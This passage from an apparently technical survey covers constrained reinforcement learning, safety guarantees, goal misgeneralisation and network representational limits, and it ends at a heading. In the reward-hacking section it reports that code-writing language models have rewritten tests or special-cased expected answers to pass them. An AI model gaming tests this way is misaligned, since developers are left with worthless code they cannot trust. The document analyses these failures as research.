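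The duality gap effectively vanished with Dijkstra's shortest-path algorithm as an exact solver, and fell more slowly when a single policy gradient step replaced the solver. In both cases the agent ended up using the safe bridge.

This test makes it easy to recover a safe policy from the multiplier. The constraint allows the agent to use the unsafe bridge 1% of the time, so never using it loses only about 1% of the difference in return between the two routes, compared with the best policy. Any sufficiently large multiplier leads to the policy that never uses the unsafe bridge. If the constraint allowed the unsafe bridge half the time, always avoiding it would lose half the difference, and always using it would violate the constraint.

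In *Safe Policies*, the agent moves through a continuous space with five obstacles, and each constraint requires a safety level of 0.999. After about 10,000 of 40,000 iterations, average safety had reached this level for all five obstacles. The final multipliers ranged from 1.128 for the easiest obstacle to 2.835 for the hardest. Fixing all five multipliers at the lowest value gave an unsafe policy, and fixing them at the highest gave a safe policy with less reward. These results support adjusting the multipliers automatically, but they don't support the duality theorem, because the policy was a Gaussian with a fixed width, which is far from ε-universal.

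### Why the right multiplier may not give the right policy

*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) shows that the courier's difficulty is general. At the optimal multipliers, every optimal policy of the constrained problem maximises the Lagrangian, but many other policies may maximise it too. The Lagrangian is an ordinary return, so some deterministic policy maximises it. Whenever the constrained problem requires a random policy, this deterministic policy is not a solution.

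Their example is a monitoring task with a middle region and two outer regions. The agent must spend at least a third of its time in each outer region and as much of the rest as possible in the middle. From the middle it has to move to an outer region, and from there it can stay or return. Choosing between the two available moves with equal probability is optimal. But if both multipliers are below 1, the policy that maximises the Lagrangian spends half its time in the middle and too little in at least one outer region. If one multiplier is above 1 and larger than the other, the agent stays in that region forever. If both equal 1, every policy maximises the Lagrangian, so maximising it doesn't determine which policy to use.

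Dual descent on the courier's problem eventually switches between the fast road and the slow road. Each fast round raises the multiplier by 8η and each slow round lowers it by 2η, so there are four slow rounds for every fast one. The average cost is exactly 2 and the average return is exactly 14, although each individual policy is either unsafe or overcautious.

Many convergence theorems for primal-dual methods, which update the policy and the multipliers together, guarantee the performance of this average, a mixture that draws one of the past policies at random. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, object that this requires storing every past policy and that the constraint holds only on average over the draw. In the courier example, one draw in five selects a policy that sends the courier past the school every day.

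### Switching policies during deployment

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues respond by continuing to update the multipliers after training. They train a policy that takes the multipliers as an additional input and maximises the Lagrangian for each value they might take. During deployment, the multipliers increase when the agent falls behind on a requirement and decrease when it is ahead, so they record past violations and the policy's actions change in response.

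Their theorem assumes that the policy maximises the Lagrangian exactly at every multiplier, that some policy satisfies the constraints with slack, and that the agent's experience gives unbiased estimates. The long-run average then satisfies every constraint with probability 1, and the long-run average reward falls short of the optimum by at most a multiple of the step size. In the monitoring task, the agent never spent exactly a third of any ten-step stretch in the first outer region, but it spent a third of its time there on average across all the stretches. In a continuous version with four regions, all 100 test runs of 200,000 steps met the requirements.

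The method avoids searching for one random policy, but it demands more of the network, which has to be optimal for every multiplier. The guarantee also concerns long-run averages, so it can allow early violations. Suppose the courier may use the fast road on 20% of days in the long run, and the multiplier starts at zero and changes by half of each day's excess. The multiplier reaches 2 after five days on the fast road, and the discounted cost of those days is already 4.1, about twice the original budget.

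*Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) tracks the budget directly by adding a running total of constraint information to the state. It contrasts this with an earlier method that assigns a reward of minus infinity once the agent exceeds the budget, to try to meet the constraint in almost every run. The newer method keeps the modified reward bounded, which helps limit total reward loss and total constraint violation, but it does not aim to meet the constraint in every run.

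### Methods whose last policy converges

Another solution is to change the problem so that the Lagrangian has a single maximiser. Ding and colleagues add an entropy bonus for the policy and a quadratic penalty on the multiplier. For the courier, an entropy bonus with weight 0.1 makes the probability of taking the fast road

p = 1/(1 + e^{(λ−2)/0.1}),

which falls smoothly as the multiplier rises. At λ ≈ 2.14, p is exactly 0.2. An error of 0.01 in the multiplier changes the expected cost by about 0.16, where previously it could change the cost from 0 to 10. With a weight of only 0.001, the same error again produces an almost deterministic policy.

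Ding and colleagues prove that the last policy of this method converges to an optimal constrained policy. They also analyse an optimistic gradient method, which converges without the added regularisation. With either method, the last policy can avoid violating the constraint if the agent aims for a slightly stricter one. If the courier aims for a cost of 1.8 instead of the limit of 2, its return falls by 0.4.

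Lu and colleagues compare the proven rates by the number of policy gradient evaluations. In the tabular case with one constraint, the regularised method needs on the order of 1/e⁶ evaluations to reach a target error e, ignoring logarithmic factors, or a million for e = 0.1 before constants. The optimistic method needs a number that grows only logarithmically in 1/e, but the constants in its rate may be unbounded. Lu and colleagues' own method needs on the order of 1/e^{3.5} evaluations, about 3,200 for the same target, and their result covers several constraints and does not require every state to be a possible starting state.

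When the policy is not a table, the guarantees again depend on representational assumptions. For softmax policies with linear scores, Ding and colleagues' guarantee requires the class's approximation error to be at most of order e⁸, and Lu and colleagues' requires at most order e⁴. For e = 0.1, these limits are 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁴, again ignoring constants. All the other last-iterate results for general policies in Lu and colleagues' comparison assume either linear scores or a non-degenerate Fisher matrix. A neural network's Fisher matrix is degenerate at some parameter settings.

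### Risk measures and language models

An expected cost can be low even if rare outcomes are very bad. *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (Lee, Pougkakiotis and colleagues, 2025) extends the duality argument to a family of risk measures that includes the conditional value at risk, the average of the worst share β of outcomes. Each risk measure applies to individual steps, weighted by the occupancy measure, so a constraint with β = 0.05 concerns the worst 5% of discounted time.

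The calculation needs an additional variable t, which marks where the worst outcomes begin. For a fixed t, the problem is an ordinary constrained problem with zero duality gap. To extend this result to the best t, Lee and colleagues assume that Slater's condition holds for a range of values around it, and they leave open whether the gap is zero without this assumption. For ε-universal classes, they state a gap of order ε/(1−γ), again with the first power of 1/(1−γ) for unscaled sums. Their convergence proof assumes a solver whose gradients are close to those of an exact solver, and it guarantees only a near-stationary point.

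They trained agents on four navigation tasks and compared them with an unconstrained agent trained by PPO. The table gives averages over the last ten evaluation episodes.

| Task | Cost, unconstrained | Cost, constrained | Reward, unconstrained | Reward, constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Button | 150.76 | 0 | 24.29 | 2.58 |
| Circle | 206.74 | 0 | 60.18 | 39.19 |
| Goal | 45.09 | 0 | 21.89 | 13.56 |
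| Push | 38.48 | 0 | 0.93 | 2.42 |

The constrained agents had no violations in these episodes, but in Button the reward fell by almost 90%. We cannot tell how much of this loss was necessary without the optimal constrained return. The risk measure also adds little in these tasks, because each step's cost is either 0 or 1. The conditional value at risk is then the share of time in violation divided by β, up to a maximum of 1. With β = 0.05, a limit of 0.2 on the risk measure is the same as a 1% limit on the share of time in violation, which an ordinary constraint could express.

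Constrained methods for training language models treat a whole response as one action, so no error accumulates over time steps. The objective usually includes a penalty of weight β on the Kullback–Leibler divergence from a reference model. The policy that maximises the Lagrangian then multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by e^{(r−λc)/β} and renormalises. *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization* (2024) proposes a two-stage method that first finds the optimal multipliers using an explicit formula for the dual function, then solves the unconstrained problem that remains.

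The penalty also makes the maximiser unique. Suppose a reference model gives a risky answer half the time and a safe answer otherwise. The risky answer has a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, and the safe answer has a reward and cost of 0. With β = 0.5 and a cost limit of 0.1, the optimal multiplier is about 2.1, and the only policy that maximises the Lagrangian at that multiplier gives the risky answer exactly 10% of the time. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) relies on the same uniqueness to adjust a model's responses without retraining it, but notes that computing the optimal multiplier iteratively takes too much computation while the model is generating text.

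These results hold when the policy can be any distribution over responses. A trained network can only approximate the maximising policy, and training has to find that approximation. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) proves bounds on the loss of reward and the constraint violation, but leaves parameterised policies to later work because the constrained problem can be non-convex for them.

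## Safety claims that expected return does not support

A limit on expected cost allows violations as long as they are rare enough on average. Some safety requirements are stricter, for example that a vehicle must never hit an obstacle, wherever it starts. Others concern situations that never arose in training, or harms that the reward function omits. The policy class matters in all these cases, but a richer class does not always help.

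### Avoiding an obstacle from every starting point

Suppose a vehicle drives at constant speed towards an obstacle in the middle of a road. The best policy swerves left from the left half of the road and right from the right half. A standard network that outputs a single steering angle changes that angle continuously with the vehicle's position. If it steers left at one edge of the road and right at the other, it must steer straight somewhere in between.

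A proof that some vehicle crashes has to cover the whole path, because a vehicle that steers straight for an instant could still turn later. Suppose the steering rule and the vehicle's dynamics are both Lipschitz continuous, meaning that the change in output is at most a fixed multiple of the change in input. Then the vehicle's sideways position when it draws level with the obstacle depends continuously on where it started. Vehicles that start at the left edge of the road pass the obstacle on the left, and those that start at the right edge pass it on the right. By the intermediate value theorem, some starting position in between leads into the obstacle.

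*Policy Bifurcation in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zou, Lyu and colleagues, 2024) generalises this argument with a topological condition. It calls a set of states contractible if every closed loop in the set can shrink to a point while staying within the permitted states. A loop around an obstacle in the plane cannot shrink this way. The paper's first theorem implies that no continuous policy can produce all the best paths if they pass the obstacle on both sides. A continuous policy can still be safe by always passing on the same side, but then some vehicles must take a longer detour.

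The second theorem is stronger. If the starting states include a loop around the obstacle and the goal region is contractible, no continuous policy takes every vehicle safely to the goal by a fixed deadline. If one did, the vehicles starting on the loop would form a closed loop at every moment, and this loop would move continuously without crossing the obstacle. At the deadline it would lie in the goal region, where it could shrink to a point. The original loop could then shrink to a point without crossing the obstacle, which is impossible because it surrounds the obstacle.

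This result requires the deadline. If vehicles can stop, a continuous policy can avoid every collision by making a vehicle directly behind the obstacle slow down and wait there forever, so that it never arrives.

The set of unsafe starting points can be very small. Suppose the steering rule pushes the vehicle away from the centreline, so that its distance from the line grows by a factor of e⁵ ≈ 148 before it reaches an obstacle 2 metres wide. Only vehicles that start within 7 millimetres of the centreline then hit the obstacle. If starting positions are spread evenly over a road 4 metres wide, about one run in 300 ends in a collision. A steeper rule shrinks the range of unsafe starting positions but never eliminates it.

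Failures in such a strip barely affect average performance. Zou and colleagues trained policies for two simulated driving tasks, one with a stationary obstacle and one with another vehicle approaching from the left. The better of their two continuous baselines earned about the same return as their own method, and they found no clear violations in tests from random starting positions. The problem appeared when they started the vehicle on the centreline and 1 centimetre to either side. They also tested a mobile robot moving at 0.3 metres per second. With a continuous policy, it avoided a square obstacle when it started to one side but hit the obstacle when it started in the centre.

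These collisions are weaker evidence than the theorems, because the tested vehicles started behind the obstacle. Given enough room, a continuous policy could have kept them safe by always passing on the same side. But a policy that maximises average return need not do this. With a penalty of 100 for a collision, the strip in the calculation above reduces average return by about 0.34 per run, so a one-sided policy has a lower average return whenever its detours reduce it by more than that.

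### Two peaks instead of one action

Zou and colleagues' alternative, multimodal policy optimization (MUPO), outputs a mixture of two Gaussians and executes the mean of the one with the larger weight. Suppose one component steers left and the other right. As the starting position moves across the road, the weight of the left component can fall smoothly from 0.99 to 0.01 while both means stay fixed. Probability shifts from one peak to the other without concentrating on the angles in between, which a single smoothly changing action would have to pass through.

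L1 distance from the optimal policy is a poor guide to safety here. At the centreline, a mixture with two narrow, equally weighted peaks is at a distance of about 1 from a policy that always swerves left. As with the braking rule, no policy whose action distribution varies continuously with the state can be closer than this on both sides of the threshold. Yet an action from either peak is a safe way to begin the manoeuvre.

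Drawing a new action at every step would still be risky, because successive swerves to the left and right could cancel out. If the vehicle instead executes the component with the larger weight, it commits to one side, provided that moving left increases the weight on the left. The executed action then jumps at the centreline, as the theorems require. Because of this jump, errors in measuring the position can make the vehicle switch sides repeatedly while it is close to the line.

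A mixture can represent both manoeuvres, but training may still find only one. Many algorithms fit the policy by minimising the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence, which averages over the policy's own actions. If the target has two equally good peaks and the policy covers only one, this divergence is just log 2 ≈ 0.69. The forward divergence, which averages over the target's actions, is then very large because the policy gives the other peak almost no probability. MUPO adds the forward divergence early in training and gradually reduces its weight to zero.

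In Zou and colleagues' experiments, the trained policies also avoided the obstacle when starting from the central positions. However, MUPO handles constraints by subtracting a penalty from the reward, so the evidence for the policies' safety is experimental. The richer policy class removes the topological obstruction but does not guarantee that training produces a safe policy.

### Building the constraint into the network

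Another approach makes violations impossible for every setting of the weights. Min and Azizan (2024), in *HardNet*, add a final layer that moves any forbidden output into the permitted set. For a single constraint a·u ≤ b on the output u, where a and b may depend on the state, the layer computes

P(u) = u − (a/‖a‖²) · max(0, a·u − b).

An output that meets the constraint stays unchanged, and any other output moves to the nearest point on the boundary. For several constraints of the form b_low ≤ Au ≤ b_high, the layer computes

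P(u) = u + A⁺[max(0, b_low − Au) − max(0, Au − b_high)],

where A⁺ is the pseudoinverse of A. Because AA⁺ is the identity matrix, each violated constraint ends up exactly at its limit and the others do not change.

To express obstacle avoidance in this form, engineers use a control barrier function h, which is non-negative only in safe states. If the state x changes at the rate f(x) + g(x)u, they require

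∇h(x)·(f(x) + g(x)u) ≥ −αh(x)

for some α > 0. The value of h can then fall no faster than exponential decay, so it never becomes negative if it starts at or above zero.

For example, suppose a cart approaches a wall at speed u and must stay at least 1 metre away. If x is the distance to the wall, h = x − 1 and α = 0.5, the condition becomes u ≤ 0.5(x − 1). If the network outputs a speed of 3 metres per second at a distance of 5 metres, the layer reduces it to 2 metres per second. At a distance of 1 metre, the layer allows no further approach.

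Such a layer might seem to limit what the network can represent. Min and Azizan prove that it does not exclude anything useful. If plain networks can approximate every function in some family, then networks with the layer can approximate every member of the family that satisfies the constraints. For a target function f that satisfies them, the proof shows that

‖f(x) − P(u(x))‖ ≤ (1 + 2‖A⁺‖‖A‖) · ‖f(x) − u(x)‖.

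The factor in brackets is bounded if A varies continuously over a compact set of states and its rows are linearly independent at every state. A sufficiently accurate plain network therefore stays accurate after the correction. The factor is 3 for a single constraint, but about 116 for two constraints whose directions differ by 2 degrees.

The layer enforces the constraints even on an untrained network with ten units, so the network's safety does not depend on universality. The universality theorem shows only that some larger network comes close to the best policy that meets the constraints. As in the classical theorems, the size of that network depends on the target.

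Training also has to find that network, and the layer can interfere. When an output violates a constraint, the layer cancels small changes perpendicular to the boundary, so that part of the gradient disappears. In a small demonstration by Min and Azizan, gradient descent on a single data point stalled before the network reached its target. Adding a second data point or using a larger learning rate solved the problem.

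In their control experiment, a simulated vehicle must avoid two elliptical obstacles while keeping a cost low. The network sets the vehicle's linear and angular acceleration. The table compares this network with a plain network, a network trained with a penalty for violations, DC3, which corrects outputs by gradient steps, and a conventional controller. The conventional controller starts from a fixed steering rule and makes the smallest correction that satisfies the constraints.

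| Method | Cost | Largest violation | Computing time (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional controller | 948.32 | 0 | 579.29 |
| Plain network | 421.92 | 157.62 | 0.23 |
| Network with penalty | 480.10 | 6.92 | 0.22 |
| DC3 | 480.21 | 6.86 | 15.71 |
| HardNet | 518.85 | 0 | 2.71 |

HardNet's cost is 8% higher than that of the network with a penalty and 45% lower than that of the conventional controller. The table shows violations of the barrier condition, which is stricter than avoiding a collision. In the example trajectories, the penalty method and DC3 appear to avoid the obstacles even though they violate the condition.

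The fast formula can handle only as many constraints as the network has outputs. The network outputs two accelerations, so two obstacles reach this limit. A third obstacle, or limits on how hard the vehicle can brake and turn, would require a slower version that solves an optimisation problem in every state.

### Smoothness, progress and the real system

HardNet is consistent with the theorems of Zou and colleagues. In the steering example, the safe actions form two separate ranges with unsafe actions between them. A barrier condition instead allows a single convex set of actions in each state, so a continuous policy can satisfy it everywhere. Satisfying the condition does not guarantee that the vehicle will reach its goal.

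The conflict reappears once the constraints also require progress. *Universal Formulas for Safe Control and Their Neural Network Approximations* (Mestres, Cortés and Sontag, 2025) considers a point that moves in the plane with a chosen velocity and has to approach the origin while avoiding circular obstacles. One obstacle has radius 1 and is centred at (0, 2.5). At (0, 3.5), directly behind the obstacle, no velocity satisfies both the progress condition, which requires a downward speed of more than 0.35, and the safety condition, which forbids any downward motion.

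Where the constraints are compatible, Mestres and colleagues construct a controller that satisfies all of them and varies smoothly with the state. Each constraint has the form Aᵢ + Bᵢ·k < 0, where k is the action, and the controller chooses the k that minimises

−Σᵢ (‖Bᵢ‖² + ‖k‖²) / (2(Aᵢ + Bᵢ·k)).

This function is strictly convex and tends to infinity at the boundary of the permitted set, so it has a single minimum strictly inside. Finding the minimum at every instant takes time, so a trained network approximates the map from the coefficients Aᵢ and Bᵢ to the minimiser. Because the network's inputs are these coefficients instead of the state, one network can be used for any system with the same number of actions and constraints.

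A plain network only approximates the controller, so it can violate the constraints slightly. With suitable barrier functions, the system still stays close to the safe set if the approximation errors are small. Adding HardNet's layer makes the network satisfy the constraints exactly, but the resulting controller has kinks where a constraint begins to bind. Mestres and colleagues describe this as a trade-off in existing architectures, and leave open whether a network can be a smooth universal approximator and also satisfy the constraints exactly.

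The trade-off can sometimes be avoided. In the cart example, the layer outputs the smaller of the requested speed p and the limit q, which has a kink at p = q. The function −(1/β)·log(e^{−βp} + e^{−βq}) is smooth, always stays below both p and q, and comes within (log 2)/β of the smaller one. Handling many constraints on several outputs at once is harder.

Network size is another concern. According to Mestres and colleagues, approximating their controller to accuracy e with N constraints and m actions takes on the order of e^{−Nm} parameters. For e = 0.1, this is 10⁴ with two constraints and two actions, and 10¹⁰⁰ with ten of each. They nevertheless trained a six-layer network for the larger case, so they relied on its performance in simulation rather than on the bound. In the planar example with three obstacles, the plain network kept the point safe when it began at the chosen starting positions,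 but brought it only to a small neighbourhood of the origin. The network with HardNet's layer brought it to the origin.

All these guarantees depend on a valid barrier function and an accurate model. The most obvious barrier function for Min and Azizan's vehicle, its distance from an obstacle, does not work because acceleration does not immediately affect how fast the distance changes. They therefore use a function that also includes the distance's rate of change.

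An inaccurate model can make the layer unsafe even when the layer's calculation is correct. Suppose the cart's floor slopes towards the wall and adds an unmodelled 0.2 metres per second to its speed. If the network always requests the maximum speed, the cart stops 0.6 metres from the wall, where 0.5(x − 1) = −0.2. A sensor that overestimates the distance by 0.4 metres has the same effect, and a larger network would not prevent either failure.

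*Learning Safety-Compatible Observers for Unknown Systems* (Bae, Roh and Choi, 2025) addresses both problems for systems with unknown dynamics. The method learns a model of the system together with an observer, a program that estimates the state from measurements. It uses a variant of HardNet to enforce a condition that keeps the observer's error bounded, so a controller that tolerates bounded errors in the state can use the estimates. The condition applies to the learned model, so the guarantee for the real system depends on that model's accuracy.

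### States that the return does not cover

Even exact convergence to the highest return does not determine how a policy acts in states it never visits. Suppose two policies π and π′ agree in every state that π visits. In each of these states, the average advantage of π's actions, measured against π′, is zero because π′ acts the same way. By the performance difference lemma, the two policies have the same return, however much they differ elsewhere.

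If there are 100 unvisited states with two actions each, at least 2¹⁰⁰ ≈ 10³⁰ deterministic policies share the highest return. An ε-universal class contains close approximations to all of them, including the most dangerous. In a much smaller class, such as a softmax of linear scores with ten features, the policy's behaviour in visited states may determine its behaviour in the unvisited ones, but that behaviour need not be safe.

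Tabular convergence proofs avoid the problem by assuming that each state has some chance of being a starting state during training. This assumption fails when a trained agent enters an environment it has never seen. The network's action there depends on its architecture, its initial weights and what it learned in other states.

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent remains capable in a new environment but pursues something other than the reward it was trained on. The paper demonstrates this in CoinRun, a video game where an agent has to get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so running to the end earned the same reward as collecting the coin. When the researchers moved the coin elsewhere, the agent still avoided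 the obstacles but usually ran past the coin to the end.

They found similar behaviour in three other tasks:

| Task | Training | Test | Behaviour in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze with cheese | cheese in the upper right corner | cheese in a random place | goes to the upper right corner |
| Maze with two objects | target is a yellow line | a yellow gem and a red line | goes to the gem 89% of the time |
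| Keys and chests | twice as many chests as keys | twice as many keys as chests | collects all the keys before opening the last chests |

In the maze with two objects, the original reward does not determine which behaviour is correct, because neither object is a yellow line. In the keys task, the agent earned a reward only for opening chests. Collecting keys was a good strategy while keys were scarce, but the agent kept collecting them when half were useless.

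When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in 2% of the CoinRun training levels, agents ignored it much less often in the tests. The network could therefore represent a better policy, so limited representational capacity does not explain the original result. The original training levels did not reward that policy more than the one the agents learned.

A guarantee about average reward would not have implied this improvement. Collecting the coin earns 10, so an agent that completes every ordinary level but misses every displaced coin loses at most 0.2 per level on average. A proof that training comes within 0.2 of the best average reward could therefore be true of an agent that ignores displaced coins.

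Further tests showed that an agent's actor and critic networks can generalise differently from the same experience. The critic gave its highest values to positions near the end wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. When Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable, the actor went through all 114 times it reached the wall, even though the critic valued the position in front of the wall more highly. The actor had learned to move right rather than to reach the wall or the coin.

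Later experiments suggest that modest variety in training can be enough. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reproduced the original result, then trained an agent with coins placed randomly in the rightmost 20% of each level. This agent also collected coins in the rest of the level. In the first maze, however, the agents of Langosco and colleagues kept relying on the cheese's usual location until the cheese could appear over quite a large region during training.

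*CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent generalised correctly after it continued to learn in levels where the coin had moved, even though it received no information about rewards there. Seeing the coin away from the end of the level can reveal that "reach the coin" and "reach the end" are different goals, but not which one the designer intended, so the learning method has to supply some preference between them.

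### When the reward itself is wrong

Goal misgeneralisation can occur even with a perfectly specified reward, and the agent then scores poorly on that reward in a new environment. A different failure occurs when the reward is only a proxy for what the designer wants, and the agent scores well on it but does the intended task badly.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call two reward functions hackable on a set of policies if switching from one policy in the set to another can raise the return under one function and lower it under the other. They prove that, on the set of all stochastic policies, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or if one of them gives every policy the same return.

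For a finite problem, the theorem follows from the fact that return is linear in the occupancy measure. Let v₁ and v₂ be the two reward functions, projected onto the directions in which occupancy measures can differ. If neither is zero and they do not point in the same direction, consider

w = v₁/‖v₁‖ − v₂/‖v₂‖.

Moving the occupancy measure along w raises the first return and lowers the second. If we start from a policy that gives every action a positive probability, a small enough step gives another valid occupancy measure, and so another policy. Such a w exists unless v₁ and v₂ point in the same direction, in which case they rank all policies identically.

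Suppose, for example, that the true rewards in the three-armed bandit from earlier are 1, 0.9 and 0, and that a proxy gives 1, 0.1 and 0. The arms have the same order under both. Switching from always choosing the second arm to choosing the first and third with equal probability raises the proxy return from 0.1 to 0.5 but lowers the true return from 0.9 to 0.5.

Skalse and colleagues show that finite sets of policies allow exceptions. If the agent can only choose one arm and stick to it, the set contains three policies and this proxy is unhackable. A proxy of 1, 0 and 0 is also unhackable because it never reverses the true order, although it treats the second and third arms as equal.

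A neural network fits neither case exactly. Its weights vary continuously, so it can express infinitely many policies, but it usually has far fewer weights than there are state-action pairs. The proof above requires varying the policy in every direction, which such a network cannot do, so the theorem applies directly to a softmax table but not to most networks.

A local version of the argument does apply. Let g₁ and g₂ be the gradients of the two returns with respect to the weights. If both are non-zero and they do not point in exactly the same direction, a small step along g₁/‖g₁‖ − g₂/‖g₂‖ raises the first return and lowers the second. An exception requires the gradients to point in the same direction at every weight setting where both are non-zero. Exceptions are easy to construct with a single weight, because the gradients only need to have the same sign, but the condition is much stricter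 with a million weights.

A network stored on a computer has finitely many possible weights, so the finite case technically applies, but it offers little protection. If neither reward function gives two different policies exactly the same return, the pair is unhackable only if both functions rank all the policies the network can express in the same order.

However, hackability does not imply that training on the proxy causes serious harm. Suppose the bandit policy starts with probabilities of 0.01, 0.98 and 0.01 and is trained by gradient ascent on the proxy. At first, the second arm loses probability to both of the others, and the true return falls from 0.892 to about 0.887. The true return then rises towards 1 as the policy converges to the arm that is best under both reward functions.

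If the proxy reward differs from the true reward by at most δ for every state and action, each policy's returns under the two rewards differ by at most δ/(1−γ). The policy with the highest proxy return then has a true return within 2δ/(1−γ) of the optimum. For γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the loss is at most 2. This bound is useful only if the proxy is accurate everywhere, including in states that only an unusual policy would reach.

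Language models that write code show how this condition can fail. Developers often reward these models for passing automated tests, and several have reported models that rewrite the tests or write code that returns the expected answers without solving the problem. Both strategies earn full proxy reward for worthless work. If genuine solutions pass 60% of the time and special-casing the tests always works, the policy with the highest proxy return special-cases every test. A richer policy class or a better optimiser makes training more likely to find this policy.

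## Whether trained networks meet the assumptions

A universality assumption covers every policy that a network could express at some setting of its weights. Training starts from one setting and changes it in small steps, so it may reach far fewer policies. Researchers have measured this difference in game-playing agents, simulated robots and language models.

### Features that collapse during training

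A network's features are the outputs of its last hidden layer, which the final layer uses to compute the action scores. The feature rank is the number of independent directions that the feature vectors of different states effectively use. In *No Representation, No Trust*, Moalla, Miele and colleagues (2024) count the singular values needed to account for 99% of the sum of their squares. Singular values of 10, 3, 1 and 0.5 give a feature rank of 3, because the first two account for 98.9% and the first three for 99.8%.

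A rectified linear unit is dead on a batch of states if it outputs zero for all of them. Some studies also count dormant units, which are nearly inactive. Loss of plasticity is a decline in a network's ability to learn something new. To measure it, Moalla and colleagues take a network partway through training, train it for a fixed budget to imitate a randomly initialised network, and record the remaining error.

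In one study, researchers trained agents with PPO on six Atari games and four simulated robots, testing two activation functions on each robot. The policy network's feature rank eventually declined in five of the six games and in seven of the eight combinations of robot and activation function. Performance collapsed in three of the games and for three of the four robots. PPO makes several passes over each batch of experience, and extra passes made the decline start earlier. The networks also became worse at imitating new targets, most sharply around the time performance collapsed.

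The collapsed policies chose actions almost at random, with the same probabilities in every state. When every unit in the feature layer is dead, the gradient is zero for all the weights into and out of that layer, and only the biases of the output layer can still change. Gradient ascent can then reach only policies that ignore the state. With eight actions, every such policy is at an L1 distance of at least 1.75 from any policy for which each action has some state where it is taken with certainty. The same architecture could come much closer with other weights, but gradient ascent can no longer reach them.

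To guard against sudden policy changes, PPO stops a sample from contributing to the gradient once an update has moved the probability of its action beyond a set ratio. This safeguard limits the change in one state only if updates for other states don't affect the policy there, as in a tabular policy. Moalla and colleagues show how it fails when the feature rank is 1.

Suppose, for example, that two states have the single features 1 and 3, and that both actions start with probability 0.5. The first action has a positive advantage in both states. If the ratio of new to old probability is limited to 1.2, the first action's probability should stop at 0.6. It reaches 0.6 sooner in the second state, but samples from the first state keep raising it there through the shared weights. By the time it reaches 0.6 in the first state, it is 0.77 in the second. If the features were 1 and −1 instead, raising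 the probability in one state would lower it in the other, much as in the two-state problem with one shared parameter.

In the experiments, the probability ratios went furthest beyond the limit when the features were poor. On Atari this happened at single-digit feature ranks, and rank had no clear relation to the ratios while the features were still rich.

Moalla and colleagues then added a penalty on changes in the inputs to the feature layer's units. The penalty raised the feature rank, reduced violations of the limit and prevented the collapse in two Atari games. Sharing layers between the actor and the critic helped in those games, where rewards are frequent, but made the features worse in a game with rare rewards. Resetting the optimiser's running averages improved the features but did not reliably prevent collapse.

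These results come from fairly small networks without normalisation layers or weight decay, so they may not carry over to larger models. They do identify a condition that does not have to be checked in the proofs for wide networks, because features barely move in the lazy regime and the restarts in Liu and colleagues' variant of PPO keep damage from building up across rounds.

### The output layer of a language model

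A language model is a policy whose state is the text so far and whose actions are the possible next tokens (words or word fragments). Its last layer gives token v the score w_v·h, where h is a vector of D numbers computed from the text and w_v is a learned vector for the token. A matrix with one row of scores per text therefore has rank at most D. D is typically a few thousand, while the number of tokens can exceed 100,000.

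*Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck* (2017) introduced this limit as the softmax bottleneck. Let A be the matrix of the true log-probabilities. According to the theorem as restated in *Sigsoftmax* (2018), if D is less than rank(A) − 1, every setting of the weights gives the wrong distribution for at least one text. Enlarging the layers below does not change this. The theorem does not give the size of the error.

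The error can be small even when D = 2. If the token vectors are evenly spaced on a circle, an h that points towards one token's vector gives that token the highest score, and a longer h brings its probability as close to 1 as desired. But two tokens on opposite sides of the circle cannot each have a probability close to 1/2, because any nonzero h that scores them equally scores some other token higher.

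More dimensions remove most such conflicts. If the token vectors form a cyclic polytope, a classical arrangement of points, every set of D/2 tokens can share nearly all the probability in any proportions. With D = 4,096, a suitable h can then bring the model within about 0.02 in L1 distance of any distribution that puts 99% of its probability on 2,048 tokens. In *The Softmax Bottleneck Does Not Limit the Probabilities of the Most Likely Tokens*, Basri and Jacobs (2026) prove that even random token vectors can give accurate probabilities for a fairly large number of the most likely tokens. Their experiments on trained models support this.

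*Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (Izzo, 2026) tested the limit on real text. The study covered the Pythia models, with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, and counted which tokens followed about 84,000 strings in their training data. A score matrix of rank 2,560, the width of the 2.8-billion-parameter model, fitted these frequencies far better than any of the trained models did. The output layer's rank therefore explains little of the models' error on this sample. Izzo leaves open whether the fit would remain as good with many more strings. Fitting the matrix is also easier than the models' task, because the test fits a separate vector h to each string, whereas a model has to compute h from the text.

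Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024) found in *Why do small language models underperform?* that language models with fewer than 1,000 hidden dimensions tend to develop degenerate features late in training, and their performance drops.

The bottleneck may also slow learning where it does not prevent representation. The gradient with respect to the scores has V components, but only the part in a D-dimensional subspace passes back to the earlier layers. *Lost in Backpropagation* (Godey and Artzi, 2026) reports that 95–99% of the gradient's norm is lost in five model families, including Llama 3 and Qwen 3. The loss is less drastic than it sounds because the lost and surviving parts are orthogonal, so by Pythagoras's theorem the surviving part still has 14–31% of the original norm. For comparison, a random subspace with 4,096 of 128,000 dimensions would keep about 18%.

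Godey and Artzi trained models of about 2 billion parameters that differed only in the rank of the output layer. The model with rank 4,096 matched the final loss of the model with rank 32 using a sixteenth of the data. A low rank also restricts what the output layer can express, so they devised a second test in which this restriction doesn't matter. Each sequence repeats a single symbol, and a model with suitable weights can predict the sequence almost perfectly for any number of possible symbols. Training succeeded with 1,024 symbols but failed with 131,072 at every learning rate they tried.

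Part of this failure may simply come from the network seeing each symbol less often. All the runs used 41 million tokens, so the average number of occurrences per symbol fell from about 40,000 to about 300. The experiment still shows that a network can fail to learn a rule that its architecture can represent, but not how much of the failure comes from the compressed gradient.

### Preference training when the optimum is missing

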